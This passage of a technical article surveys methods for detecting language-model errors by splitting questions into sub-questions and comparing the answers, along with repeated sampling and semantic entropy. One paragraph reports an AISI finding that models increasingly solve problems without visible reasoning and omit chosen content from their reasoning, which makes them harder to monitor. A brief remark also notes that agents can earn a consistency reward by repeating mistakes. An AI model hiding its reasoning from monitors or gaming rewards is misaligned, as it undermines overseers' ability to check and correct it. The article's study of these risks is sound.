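Madhwal and colleagues tried to prevent such mismatches by writing each decomposition in a small programming-style language and checking it by hand. Each line names an answer, gives its type, such as text or a list, and states a sub-question with placeholders for earlier answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the decompositions for datasets that had none. The team dropped 55 of 1,488 questions, mostly because they were ambiguous, depended on the current date or had faulty decompositions. Checking by hand takes time for every question, and it means their results show how the disagreement check performs after people have removed most of the bad decompositions.

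Types also control only the form of an answer. The team's example splits the question "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" into three lines, which list the founding members, list their capitals and pick the northernmost capital. The last line returns a city, although the question asks for a country. When the team ran the sub-questions one at a time, a final call showed the model the original question and the chain of answers, which gave it a chance to replace the city with its country.

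A model can also write the decompositions without human checking. The parser that Wolfson and colleagues trained in 2020 was right 54% of the time. Madhwal and colleagues later inspected 120 decompositions by Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and judged 103 valid, or 86%. Stronger models probably do better, but even a small share of faulty decompositions weakens what disagreement can prove. If a share v of the decompositions is faulty, the minimum error rate becomes

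e₁ + e₂ ≥ d − v,

because any disagreement on a faulty decomposition might involve no mistake by the model. If the routes disagree on 30 questions out of 100 and 14 of the decompositions are faulty, the disagreements prove only 16 wrong answers, not 30.

Faulty versions can still be useful as statistical evidence. In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, using rephrased questions instead of decompositions. They gave the image and the model's answer to a much smaller model, which wrote new questions meant to have that answer. Each answer's score was the share of new questions on which the tested model repeated it. Many of the new questions didn't mean the same as the original, so a disagreement doesn't prove a mistake. Even so, answers with higher scores were more often right on all three datasets, though the link was weakest on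 questions designed to trick the model. The method may also inflate agreement, because a wrong answer can lead the smaller model to write a question for which that answer is right.

The last source is the tested model's own written reasoning. Bottman and colleagues used this for *thinking models*, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They had a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, search the reasoning for a first sub-question, its answer and a follow-up question. In one school-level maths problem, the task is to find how much of $15 Paul has left after buying bread, butter and juice. The extracted questions were how much Paul spent in total ($9) and how much he had left after spending that amount ($6). The thinking model then answered the follow-up question afresh, and the team compared this answer with the model's original one.

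Extraction needs no annotators, and the written reasoning need not show how the model really reached its answer, as long as the extracted questions form a valid decomposition. But according to the paper's appendix, the answer to the first sub-question comes from the original reasoning, so a mistake there can enter both routes and go unnoticed. The team also discarded about 5–15% of the reasoning texts because they contained no clear pair of questions.

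That share may grow as models write out less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to. If a model doesn't write out its steps, the tester has no decomposition to extract and must get one elsewhere.

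### How equivalence breaks

An ambiguous sub-question can make a correct answer look unreliable. Bottman and colleagues give the example "What mythology is the city where Eutychides was born in a part of?", from MuSiQue. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "Greek mythology". In the decomposition, the first sub-question was which city Eutychides was born in, and the model correctly answered Sicyon. The second was "What is Sicyon a part of?", and the model answered "Corinthia", the region of Greece where Sicyon lies. The two final answers share no words, so the agreement score was 0.

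The model's three answers were all correct, but the decomposition was faulty. Putting the birthplace question into "What is ___ a part of?" gives a question that doesn't mention mythology. Using "What mythology is ___ a part of?" instead would have kept the routes equivalent. A person or a model could check any decomposition this way by merging all the links and comparing the result with the original question.

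The test can't help if the original question is ambiguous, as in "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital?" The EU took its present name and form in 1993 with twelve members, and the northernmost of their capitals was Copenhagen. Many people would instead count the six countries that founded its predecessors in the 1950s. Of those countries' present capitals, Berlin is the northernmost, slightly further north than Amsterdam. But West Germany's capital at the time was Bonn, which is south of Amsterdam. Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands are therefore all defensible answers, and two routes could disagree because they are based on different readings of the question.

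A similar problem probably affected another question from Madhwal and colleagues, which asks for the area of the most populous city in Punjab. GPT-5.1 answered 159 km² directly. With the decomposition, it named Lahore and gave 1,772 km². The reference answer is 310 km², so the team counted both answers as wrong and attributed the errors to a gap in the model's knowledge. But Punjab is both a province of Pakistan, where the largest city is Lahore, and a state of India, where it is Ludhiana, and manual checking evidently missed this ambiguity. The decomposed answer is a standard figure for Lahore, while the reference answer is far too small for Lahore and probably refers to Ludhiana.

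A clear question can also lose context when someone splits it. Suppose a user asks for the population of the country whose capital is Tbilisi. The correct answer to the first sub-question is "Georgia", but a model then given only "What is the population of Georgia?" might give the figure for the American state. Madhwal and colleagues took this risk by asking each sub-question in a separate call, without the original question or the other steps. In another version of their test, the model received all the sub-questions together and answered them in one reply.

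Madhwal and colleagues guard against lost context by repeating the original question in the final call. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) does something similar for MuSiQue questions by asking the model the original question and giving the filled-in last sub-question as the final reasoning step. However, the model may ignore the sub-answers and answer the original question directly, which means the two routes are no longer separate. For questions about a passage, Bottman and colleagues instead put the passage before every prompt.

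A sub-question may also assume something false. The template "Who was ___'s wife?" works when the President is Harry Truman, but it fails for the question "Who was First Lady when the Pony Express began?" James Buchanan, President in 1860, never married, and his niece Harriet Lane acted as First Lady. A model that answers "Harriet Lane" to the original question and "He had no wife" to the last sub-question is right both times.

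Missing answers cause a related problem. When Madhwal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the father of Anwer Ali's father, it answered the first sub-question with "Unknown". The next sub-question became "Who is the father of Unknown?", and the model answered "Unknown" again. Asked directly, it answered "the grandfather of Anwer Ali", which is true but doesn't name him. The study counted this as a disagreement between two wrong answers. A tester could instead stop the chain when a step has no answer and treat the question as unanswered.

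Finally, a question may have several valid answers. In Bottman and colleagues' example, a thinking model has to name the husband of the female star of *Gone with the Wind*. Vivien Leigh married twice, and the decomposed answer combined both husbands' names into "Herbert Holman Laurence Olivier". The direct answer was Clark Gable, her co-star, so the disagreement exposed a real mistake. But if one answer had been Holman and the other Olivier, the disagreement would have shown only that the question didn't specify which marriage.

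### Deciding whether two answers agree

The simplest rule is *exact match*, which treats two answers as the same only if their text is identical. Khan and Fu used it to count repeated answers. It produces a false disagreement whenever a model words the same answer differently.

*Token overlap* gives partial credit for shared words. Both answers are converted to lower case, and punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" are removed. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. Bottman and colleagues used this score for MuSiQue and for HotpotQA, a set of questions based on linked Wikipedia pages. When they needed a yes-or-no result, they counted a score of at least 0.5 as agreement. "Bess Truman" and "Harry Truman" share one word, so they score 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5 and count as the same answer.

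For other kinds of answer, Bottman and colleagues used rules to pick out the value. On DROP, a set of questions about passages, many of which require counting or arithmetic to answer, they compared the numbers in the two answers and used token overlap only when there were no numbers to compare. On StrategyQA, whose answers are all yes or no, they took the first "yes", "no", "true" or "false" in each answer. These rules can also make mistakes. Comparing only numbers would treat "2 months" and "2 years" as equal, and the yes/no rule would count "There is no doubt that it is true" as a no.

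*Mutual entailment* compares the meanings of two answers. A language model trained to recognise implications judges whether each answer implies the other, and the answers agree only if both implications hold. Researchers commonly use this to group repeated samples by meaning. Two answers count as different if one is more specific than the other. For example, "in the Coast Range of Oregon" implies "in Oregon", but "in Oregon" does not imply "in the Coast Range of Oregon".

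Madhwal and colleagues used a *model as judge*, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the question, both answers and ten written rules. The rules allow aliases, different spellings of the same unit ("km" and "kilometers"), and extra detail that doesn't contradict the other answer. Dates must match exactly, but other numbers may differ by up to 5% or 0.5, whichever is larger. If the question doesn't ask for a complete list, a partial list matches the whole list.

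The table applies four of these methods to five pairs of answers. The last column shows the decision that Madhwal and colleagues' written rules imply, though a model applying them could decide differently.

| Answers | Exact match | Token overlap | Number or yes/no rule | Judge's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "five" and "5" | differ | differ (0) | agree | agree |
| "8-yard TD pass" and "3-yard TD pass" | differ | agree (0.67) | differ | differ |
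| "Bess Truman" and "Harry Truman" | differ | agree (0.50) | does not apply | differ |
| "Yes" and "Yes, but only in some states" | differ | differ (0.29) | agree | agree |
| "519" and "500" | differ | differ (0) | differ | agree |

Token overlap treats "five" and "5" as different answers and misses the real disagreement between the two touchdown passes. The judge's rules handle both cases correctly, but they would also accept 500 as a match for 519 home runs. Allowing small differences makes sense for populations and areas, which vary between sources, but less sense for exact counts.

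Tolerant rules can also produce disagreement without error. Suppose the reference answer is 105, the direct answer is 100 and the decomposed answer is 110. Under Madhwal and colleagues' rules, both answers are correct because each is within 5% of 105, but they disagree because they differ by more than 5%. The list rule has the same effect because "Holman" and "Olivier" each match a list of both husbands but not each other. The minimum error rate relies on two correct answers always agreeing, so it is exact only under a rule that guarantees this.

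Both teams tried to reduce variation in the answers before comparing them. Bottman and colleagues told models to answer in a few words without explanation. Madhwal and colleagues asked for full names, standard date formats and consistent units, and supplied a reference date for questions about "now".

Bottman and colleagues argue that the comparison rule should suit the type of answer the question requires, so that "two" and "2" count as the same value. They used the same rule to compare the two routes and to mark answers against the key. Their results on DROP show how much the choice of rule matters. For twelve models, they measured the correlation between how often a model's routes agreed and how often its direct answers were right, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

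| Rule used on DROP | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number equality, with token overlap as a fallback | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.72 |
| Token overlap alone | 0.67 |
| DROP's original scoring rule | 0.37 |

The original rule treats "five" and "5" as different answers, and with twelve models its correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance. Bottman and colleagues' preferred rule gives the highest correlation of the four, so the judge's 0.72 is a useful check that the relationship doesn't depend on using that rule.

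On StrategyQA, the comparison rule changed the sign of the correlation between models' accuracy and how often their repeatedly sampled short direct answers agreed. The correlation was −0.28 when the team compared answers by token overlap and +0.70 with the yes/no rule. Token overlap gave lower agreement scores to models that added explanations to their answers, even when every sample gave the same yes or no.

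## Comparing direct answers with step-by-step answers

Between August 2022 and June 2023, Chen and colleagues tested compositional consistency on OpenAI models up to GPT-4. They count a model as consistent only if its direct and decomposed answers agree and it also gets the sub-question right. For (2 × 3) + 4, for example, the model answers 2 × 3, then adds 4 to its own answer, and separately answers the whole question. The table shows four possible outcomes.

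| Answer to 2 × 3 | Decomposed answer | Direct answer | Verdict under the 2023 definition | Do the final answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 10 | consistent | yes |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | inconsistent | no |
| 7 | 11 | 11 | inconsistent | yes |
| 7 | 11 | 10 | left out | no |

Chen and colleagues excluded the last case because (2 × 3) + 4 and 7 + 4 are different questions, so different answers to them don't contradict each other. A user without an answer key can't apply this definition, because it depends on knowing that 2 × 3 is 6. A user who compared only the final answers would see a disagreement in the excluded case and miss the shared error of 11. The 2023 consistency rates therefore don't translate directly into rates of agreement.

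The arithmetic test used 400 random expressions with numbers up to 999 and up to five levels of brackets. The team replaced one bracketed part at a time with the model's own answer to that part, then asked for the total again. GPT-4 was consistent less than 50% of the time. In 90% of the inconsistencies across the models, the model answered the bracketed part correctly but gave two different totals.

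The other test used 400 questions from GeoQuery, a dataset of US geography questions that a model must translate into database queries. A model counted as consistent if it correctly translated a phrase such as "city with the most population" and used the same translation inside its query for "Which state has the city with the most population?" GPT-4 was consistent less than 65% of the time. Some failures may only be differences in notation. In one example, a model wrote `stateid('texas')` for the word "Texas" alone and `state(name("texas"))` for the same word in a longer question.

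GPT-4 is now an old model, but models can still answer every sub-question correctly and get the whole question wrong. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested two-step questions in several languages and found that even when a model answered both sub-questions correctly, it got the whole question wrong up to 18% of the time.

### From a consistency rate to a verdict on each answer

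Chen and colleagues measured each model's overall consistency, whereas Yang and colleagues used the comparison to accept or reject individual answers from models that answer questions about images. A model called InternVL is given the image and writes four to six sub-questions on average, depending on the dataset. The tested model answers them. The tested model and a small text-only model that isn't given the image then separately combine the sub-answers into a final answer.

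The team added the text-only model because a model may repeat its first answer regardless of what the sub-answers imply. In one example, the tested model correctly identified some birds as geese in reply to a sub-question, but still repeated its wrong direct answer. The text-only model used the sub-answer and reached a different conclusion, which exposed the mistake.

The method accepts the direct answer if both combined answers match it and rejects it if neither does. If only one matches, InternVL writes more sub-questions and both models answer again. If their verdicts now agree, the method uses that shared verdict. If neither verdict has changed, it uses the verdict of the text-only model, which Yang and colleagues consider more objective. If both have changed, it uses the tested model's verdict, because Yang and colleagues take the change as a sign that the new sub-answers overcame that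 model's bias.

The rules for these last two cases are equivalent. Each verdict is either "accept" or "reject", and the two models started with opposite verdicts, so if both flip, the tested model ends up with the text-only model's original verdict. The method therefore returns the text-only model's original verdict whenever the extra sub-questions fail to resolve the disagreement.

Yang and colleagues scored the verdicts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the verdict (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and the truth (1 for right, 0 for wrong). With yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share of answers misjudged. They tested three models on six datasets and compared their method with asking the model for a confidence level, paraphrasing the question, and perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer is under the model's probabilities.

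| Tested model | Misjudged by the best earlier method | Misjudged by the best version of decomposition | Relative reduction | Which version was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 34.3% | 31.3% | 8.7% | text-only model, with extra sub-questions |
| Idefics2 8B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 14.3% | both models |
| InternVL 1.5 | 27.6% | 26.8% | 2.9% | tested model alone |

A different version of the method was best for each model, and the team could identify it only from the results. A user who decided in advance to use the version with both models would misjudge 29.1% of InternVL's answers, more than with perplexity. However, the team also gave perplexity and paraphrasing an advantage by tuning their cut-offs on the test results.

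Accepting every answer is another useful baseline. For InternVL, this misjudges about 32% of answers on average, so decomposition helps. But on SNLI-VE, which asks whether an image supports a statement, accepting every answer misjudges 29.8%, while the versions of decomposition misjudge between 33.2% and 36.3%, so a user would do better without the check on that dataset.

The method also improved effective reliability, which penalizes accepted wrong answers, but this isn't evidence independent of the Brier score. With yes-or-no verdicts, the two metrics always add up to the model's accuracy, so they rank all methods identically for a given model and dataset.

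Nobody checked that the sub-questions were equivalent to the original question, so a disagreement in this study doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. InternVL also had the image as input when it generated the sub-questions, so they may have included details that the weaker models had missed. This could help explain why the gain was smallest for InternVL itself, although its greater accuracy left fewer errors to find.

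### Saying "I don't know" when the answers conflict

Madhwal and colleagues tested nine models on 1,433 factual questions with hand-checked decompositions. The questions came from six datasets (Bamboogle, CRAG, FRAMES, HotpotQA, Mintaka and MuSiQue), and the models had to answer them from memory. Six of the models were open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

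Each model gave a direct answer and two decomposed answers to every question. It answered all the sub-questions in one reply in the *assistive* version and each in a separate call in the *incremental* version. The rule of saying "I don't know" when the direct and decomposed answers conflict works with either version.

The assistive prompt included a few worked examples but the direct prompt had none, so some disagreements may come from the examples rather than the decomposition.

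The main rival method was to show the model the question and its own answer again, ask for a yes or no on whether it was sure, and reject the answer if it said no. Another was to tell the model that it could say "I don't know" and show it 15 examples, including four questions it had previously got wrong. Unlike the disagreement rule, this requires an answer key to choose the examples.

With the assistive version, the disagreement rule had a higher F1 than "Are you sure?" in 17 of the 18 combinations of three models and six datasets, and a higher AUROC in 16. The table averages the results over the six datasets and also shows the F1 of a method that rejects every answer.

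| Model | Accuracy of direct answers | F1, "Are you sure?" | F1, disagreement | F1, reject everything | AUROC, "Are you sure?" | AUROC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 73% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Most of the gain came from catching more wrong answers. On Bamboogle, Llama's expressed uncertainty flagged only 37% of its wrong answers, while disagreement between its answers flagged 90%.

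The exception was GPT-5.1 on CRAG, where "Are you sure?" had an F1 of 0.66 and disagreement had an F1 of only 0.53. GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer directly and step by step, so the disagreement rule caught only 40% of its errors. Rejecting an answer if either method flagged it raised F1 to 0.75. The two methods evidently caught different mistakes, since GPT-5.1 sometimes expressed doubt about an answer it had repeated and sometimes confirmed one that the decomposition contradicted.

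The check costs much more than a follow-up question.

| Method | Average tokens per question | Relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 833 | 1.0 |
| "Are you sure?" | 1,054 | 1.3 |
| Disagreement, assistive | 4,702 | 5.6 |
| Disagreement, incremental | 4,912 | 5.9 |

About nine-tenths of the tokens (word fragments) in the assistive check are input that the model reads, and it writes only 2.5 times as much as it does for a direct answer. Providers usually charge more for output than for input, so the difference in price may be smaller than the table suggests. But the figures leave out the human work of checking the decompositions.

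### Scores that rise without better detection

The disagreement rule has its highest F1 scores on the weakest model, mostly because that model is wrong so often. On FRAMES, only 11.6% of Qwen3-8B's direct answers were right, so rejecting all of them gives an F1 of 0.94. The disagreement rule scored about the same, with 0.93 for the assistive version and 0.94 for the incremental one.

AUROC is a fairer measure. For a yes-or-no check, it is the average of the share of wrong answers the check rejects and the share of right answers it accepts. On FRAMES, the assistive check rejected 92% of Qwen's wrong answers and accepted about 56% of its right ones, for an AUROC of 0.74. A check that rejected every answer would score 0.5.

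In terms of question counts, Qwen answered about 34 of the 293 FRAMES questions (12%) correctly. Its direct and assistive answers agreed on about 41 questions, and about 19 of those answers (46%) were right. Agreement is therefore informative, but a user who trusted every answer that passed this check would still be wrong more than half the time.

Madhwal and colleagues also introduce a "reliability multiplier" to measure how strongly agreement indicates a correct answer. It is the number of correct direct answers where the routes agreed, divided by the number where they disagreed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka, it exceeded 50.

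This number depends heavily on how often the routes agree in general. If they agree on a share c of all questions, and agreement has nothing to do with correctness, the multiplier is

c / (1 − c).

It is already 9 when the routes agree 90% of the time. The next table compares this baseline with the reported multipliers for the assistive version.

| Model and dataset | Routes agree | Multiplier if agreement were unrelated to correctness | Reported multiplier |
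|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MuSiQue | 12.8% | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bamboogle | 17.9% | 0.22 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Bamboogle | 48.0% | 0.92 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 64.9% | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mintaka | 93.3% | 13.9 | 50.2 |

Every reported figure is above its baseline, so agreement was informative in all five cases. This is true even for Qwen on MuSiQue, where a multiplier below 1 does not mean that agreement was a bad sign. Much of Gemini's 50 is due to its routes nearly always agreeing.

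Madhwal and colleagues conclude from the multiplier that the signal is strongest for the most capable models. The AUROC results for the three models in the main comparison don't support this, since GPT-5.1 has the lowest average. A shared answer from GPT-5.1 is more likely to be right than one from Qwen, largely because GPT-5.1 is more accurate overall.

They also report correlations of up to 0.98 between accuracy and consistency across models and datasets. A correlation this high shows that more accurate models tend to be more consistent, but a user can't use it to decide which of one model's answers to reject.

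Bottman and colleagues came closest to a replication. They studied twelve models and also found that agreement was a sign of correctness. Madhwal and colleagues also tested a few of those models.

### Why disagreement detects errors better than it repairs them

When two answers from one of the strongest models conflict, a user usually can't find the right one among them. Madhwal and colleagues broke down the disagreements for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by which answer was right.

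| When the answers disagreed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only the decomposed answer was right | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Only the direct answer was right | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Both were wrong | 67.1% | 66.5% |

For GPT-5.1, rejecting the direct answer was correct about 82% of the time, because that answer was wrong in the first and last rows. Replacing it with the decomposed answer would have corrected 15.3% of the cases and turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 17.6%. Even always choosing the better of the two answers would have corrected only 15.3%.

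In the earlier example, with ten possible answers and two independent routes each right 80% of the time, both answers were wrong in only 10% of disagreements. The real figure is much higher because the same questions are hard on both routes. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that a model recalls a fact it knows in much the same way each time but makes up different answers when it doesn't know. Splitting the question can reveal that the model is guessing, but it can't supply the missing fact. Faulty questions may also explain a few of the cases where both answers were wrong, such as the one about the most populous city in Punjab.

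Decomposition helps when the model has the facts but fails to combine them. Asked directly when work began on the world's second-longest road tunnel, GPT-5.1 answered 2002. When given the sub-questions, it identified the tunnel as the Yamate Tunnel in Tokyo and answered 1992, which matches the reference answer.

Answering step by step can also lead a model away from the right answer. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly gave the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*, a fantasy game book. When it had to name the artist first, it named Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore and gave Parkinson's birth date. Madhwal and colleagues suspect that in such cases the model reaches the direct answer by a shortcut, without using the intermediate fact.

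Decomposition often makes weaker models more accurate. On Bamboogle, Llama 3.3 70B got 46% of questions right directly and 72% right with the assistive version. The disagreement rule also had its highest AUROC in the main comparison, 0.91, with this model and dataset. But the assistive answer is more likely to be correct, so a user who already has it should probably use it instead of abstaining. For GPT-5.1, the assistive version changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points on any dataset, so abstaining makes more sense.

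#### Choosing the most consistent set of claims

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) tries to find the right answer by comparing many related claims instead of two final answers. The method takes a statement that is either true or false and asks the model to explain why it is true and, separately, why it is false.

The method then tests each explanation by prompting the model to judge whether it and its negation are true. If the model labels one true and the other false, the explanation counts as stable. If the model gives both the same label, the method prompts it for further explanations of why the first might be true or false. The method goes at most two levels deep and discards branches that never reach a stable explanation.

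This leaves a set of claims with two kinds of constraint. One kind records how firmly the model accepts or rejects a claim. If the model gives a probability p of "true" to the claim and q to its negation, the weight of the claim is

(p − q) / (p + q).

The other kind of constraint records that one claim supports or contradicts another. A standard algorithm then labels each claim true or false to maximize the total weight of the satisfied constraints.

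The statement "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars" can serve as an example, with invented weights. The model gives a weight of 0.9 to the claim that Kirk is a character in Star Trek, which counts against the statement with a weight of 0.8. It gives only 0.3 to the claim that Kirk commands a ship in the Star Wars films, which counts in favour with a weight of 0.6. If the statement is true, the algorithm must reject the Star Trek claim or its link to the statement, giving up a weight of at least 0.8. If the statement is false, the algorithm can reject the Star Wars claim and give up only 0.3. Because this is the smaller loss, it answers "false", even though the model produced arguments for both sides.

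Jung and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-3 on three sets of true-or-false statements. The table includes self-consistency decoding for comparison.

| Dataset | Plain prompt | Self-consistency decoding | Maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense (common sense) | 58.1% | 61.4% | 72.5% |
| CSQA 2.0 (common sense) | 54.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| CREAK (facts about people and things) | 60.3% | 70.5% | 85.2% |

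These gains are large, but correcting answers is easier here than for the questions Madhwal and colleagues used, because if a model labels a statement both true and false, one of the labels must be right. The method could also draw on up to 18 explanations per statement, while the disagreement rule has only one other answer. In the main experiments, a separate model trained on human-labelled examples judged which claims supported or contradicted each other, so the improvement didn't come entirely from GPT-3's own answers. The method can also fail when a model gives a false answer and false reasons that fit it, because the most consistent set of claims is then wrong.

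### Agents that take several steps

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching for documents, reading them and giving an answer. Most 2026 studies of agent consistency repeat the same task rather than split it up in equivalent ways. They are relevant to decomposition mainly because they show the same gap between detecting errors and repairing them.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran agents based on four models ten times each on 200 HotpotQA questions, for 8,000 runs in total. The table compares taking the most common answer from three runs with answering only if all three agree.

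| Model | Accuracy of one run | Most common of three answers | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most two percentage points, while abstaining added 6 to 14 for three of the models. Mehta explains that an early wrong action often commits the agent to a wrong path, and that many runs go wrong in the same way. 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where the agent behaved consistently, compared with 25% of Llama's.

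Abstaining barely helped Gemini, yet its failures were the easiest to detect from its actions. Counting the different action sequences it took detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.78. So for some agents, comparing steps may reveal more than comparing final answers. Difficulty explains part of the link between consistency and accuracy, because agents are both less consistent and less accurate on hard questions. After adjusting for difficulty, Mehta still found a link for three of the models but none for Claude.

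*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) supports comparing steps. When agents chose the same tools in the same order across repeated runs, they were right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when their choices varied. Differences in the inputs they passed to the tools had no clear link to accuracy. Their written outputs matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when they had used the same tools in the same order, so an exact comparison of the text would have been useless.

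*Equivalent* also needs a different definition for agents, because a task may result in a change in the world instead of an answer. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats two task descriptions as equivalent if they should leave the system in the same final state, such as a calendar with a particular meeting booked. The agent's actions and messages may differ.

This definition would extend to decompositions. A tester could give an agent the whole task, restore the system to its starting state, give the agent the same task one part at a time, and compare the two final states. Without the reset, a meeting booked on the first attempt could block the same slot on the second. Even if the final states match, the agent may have done something harmful along the way that comparing calendars wouldn't show, such as sending a private document to the wrong person.

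Later work has moved in other directions. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines whether an agent uses a coherent strategy across different tasks, and finds that agents that behave consistently when repeating one task may still lack such a strategy. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) measures how much an agent's behaviour varies after identical histories, and rewards lower variation during training. This training makes agents more predictable, but it could make consistency less useful for detecting errors, because an agent can earn the reward by repeating the same mistake.

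## What decomposition adds to repeated sampling

A user can also look for disagreement by asking the same question several times, because language models generate text partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. Repeated sampling doesn't require splitting the question or judging whether two versions of it are equivalent. Comparing decompositions is therefore worth the extra work only if it catches errors that repeated sampling misses.

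### From voting to a confidence score

Wang and colleagues designed self-consistency decoding to improve answers, not to check them. It has three steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample many reasoning chains for the same question (40 in the main experiments).
3. Ignore the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

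In one example, Google's PaLM model is told that Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and must work out how far he travelled between the stops. When PaLM always chose the most likely next word, it answered 60 − 20 = 40. One sampled chain of reasoning calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Voting among sampled answers works when correct reasoning leads to one answer and mistakes lead to many different ones. It raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

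Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the chains to which PaLM assigned higher probabilities. The result (74.1%) was almost the same as when they counted the answers without weighting, because PaLM assigned all the chains similar probabilities.

They then noticed that accuracy was higher on questions where a larger share of the chains agreed with the winning answer, and suggested using that share as a measure of confidence. Other researchers have since calculated confidence differently. Bottman and colleagues average the agreement between every pair of samples, while *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses the entropy of the vote counts.

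### Semantic entropy

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, pointed out that applying it to the text of a model's answers confuses wording with meaning. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France says "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy of the three texts is 0.94. The first two mean the same thing, so their combined probability is 0.9, and the entropy over meanings is 0.33.

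Semantic entropy is the entropy of the meanings. To estimate it, one samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, and treats each group's share of the samples as its probability. For groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on,

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Suppose ten samples for the First Lady question contain seven answers that mean Bess Truman, two that mean Eleanor Roosevelt and one that means Mamie Eisenhower. The semantic entropy is

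−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Without the grouping step, ten answers that were all worded differently would give a result of 2.30, the same as ten unrelated guesses.

The next table compares the three scores for several ways in which ten samples could divide.

| Sizes of the groups | Share for the most common answer | Share of pairs that agree | Semantic entropy |
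|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| ten groups of 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.30 |

The vote share ignores how the minority answers divide, while the other two scores take this into account.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method with ten samples per question on open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. The grouping can cause false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The method put these in different groups and flagged the answer as unreliable.

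Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The term excludes errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned in training. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that semantic entropy did about as well as guessing on errors that a model repeats in every sample.

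Researchers have proposed many other scores based on repeated samples. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) covers methods that turn each answer into a point in space and measure how similar the points are or how large an area they cover. These scores measure spread differently, but all start from a set of answers to one prompt.

More samples only make the estimate of that spread more precise. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats voting as an estimate of the model's own probabilities, and finds that the winning answer gradually settles on the one the model is most likely to give. That answer may be wrong. If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote 75% of the time with 11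 samples and 98% of the time with 101.

### Varying the route instead of the run

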